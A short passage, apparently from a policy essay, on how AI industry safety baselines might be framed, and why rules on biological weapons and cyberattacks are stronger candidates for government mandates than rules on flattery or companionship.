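But if companies expect that a court may treat the baseline as the standard of care, or that a regulator may impose it on everyone, their lawyers will ask for vaguer wording and fewer numbers. The organizers could limit this by deciding in advance which rules they want governments to adopt. Rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks are the natural candidates, because one holdout can undo much of the members' work there. Rules on flattery or companionship can do much of their good without the holdouts, so there is less reason to make them mandatory, and keeping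 them voluntary would make it easier for developers to promise something specific.
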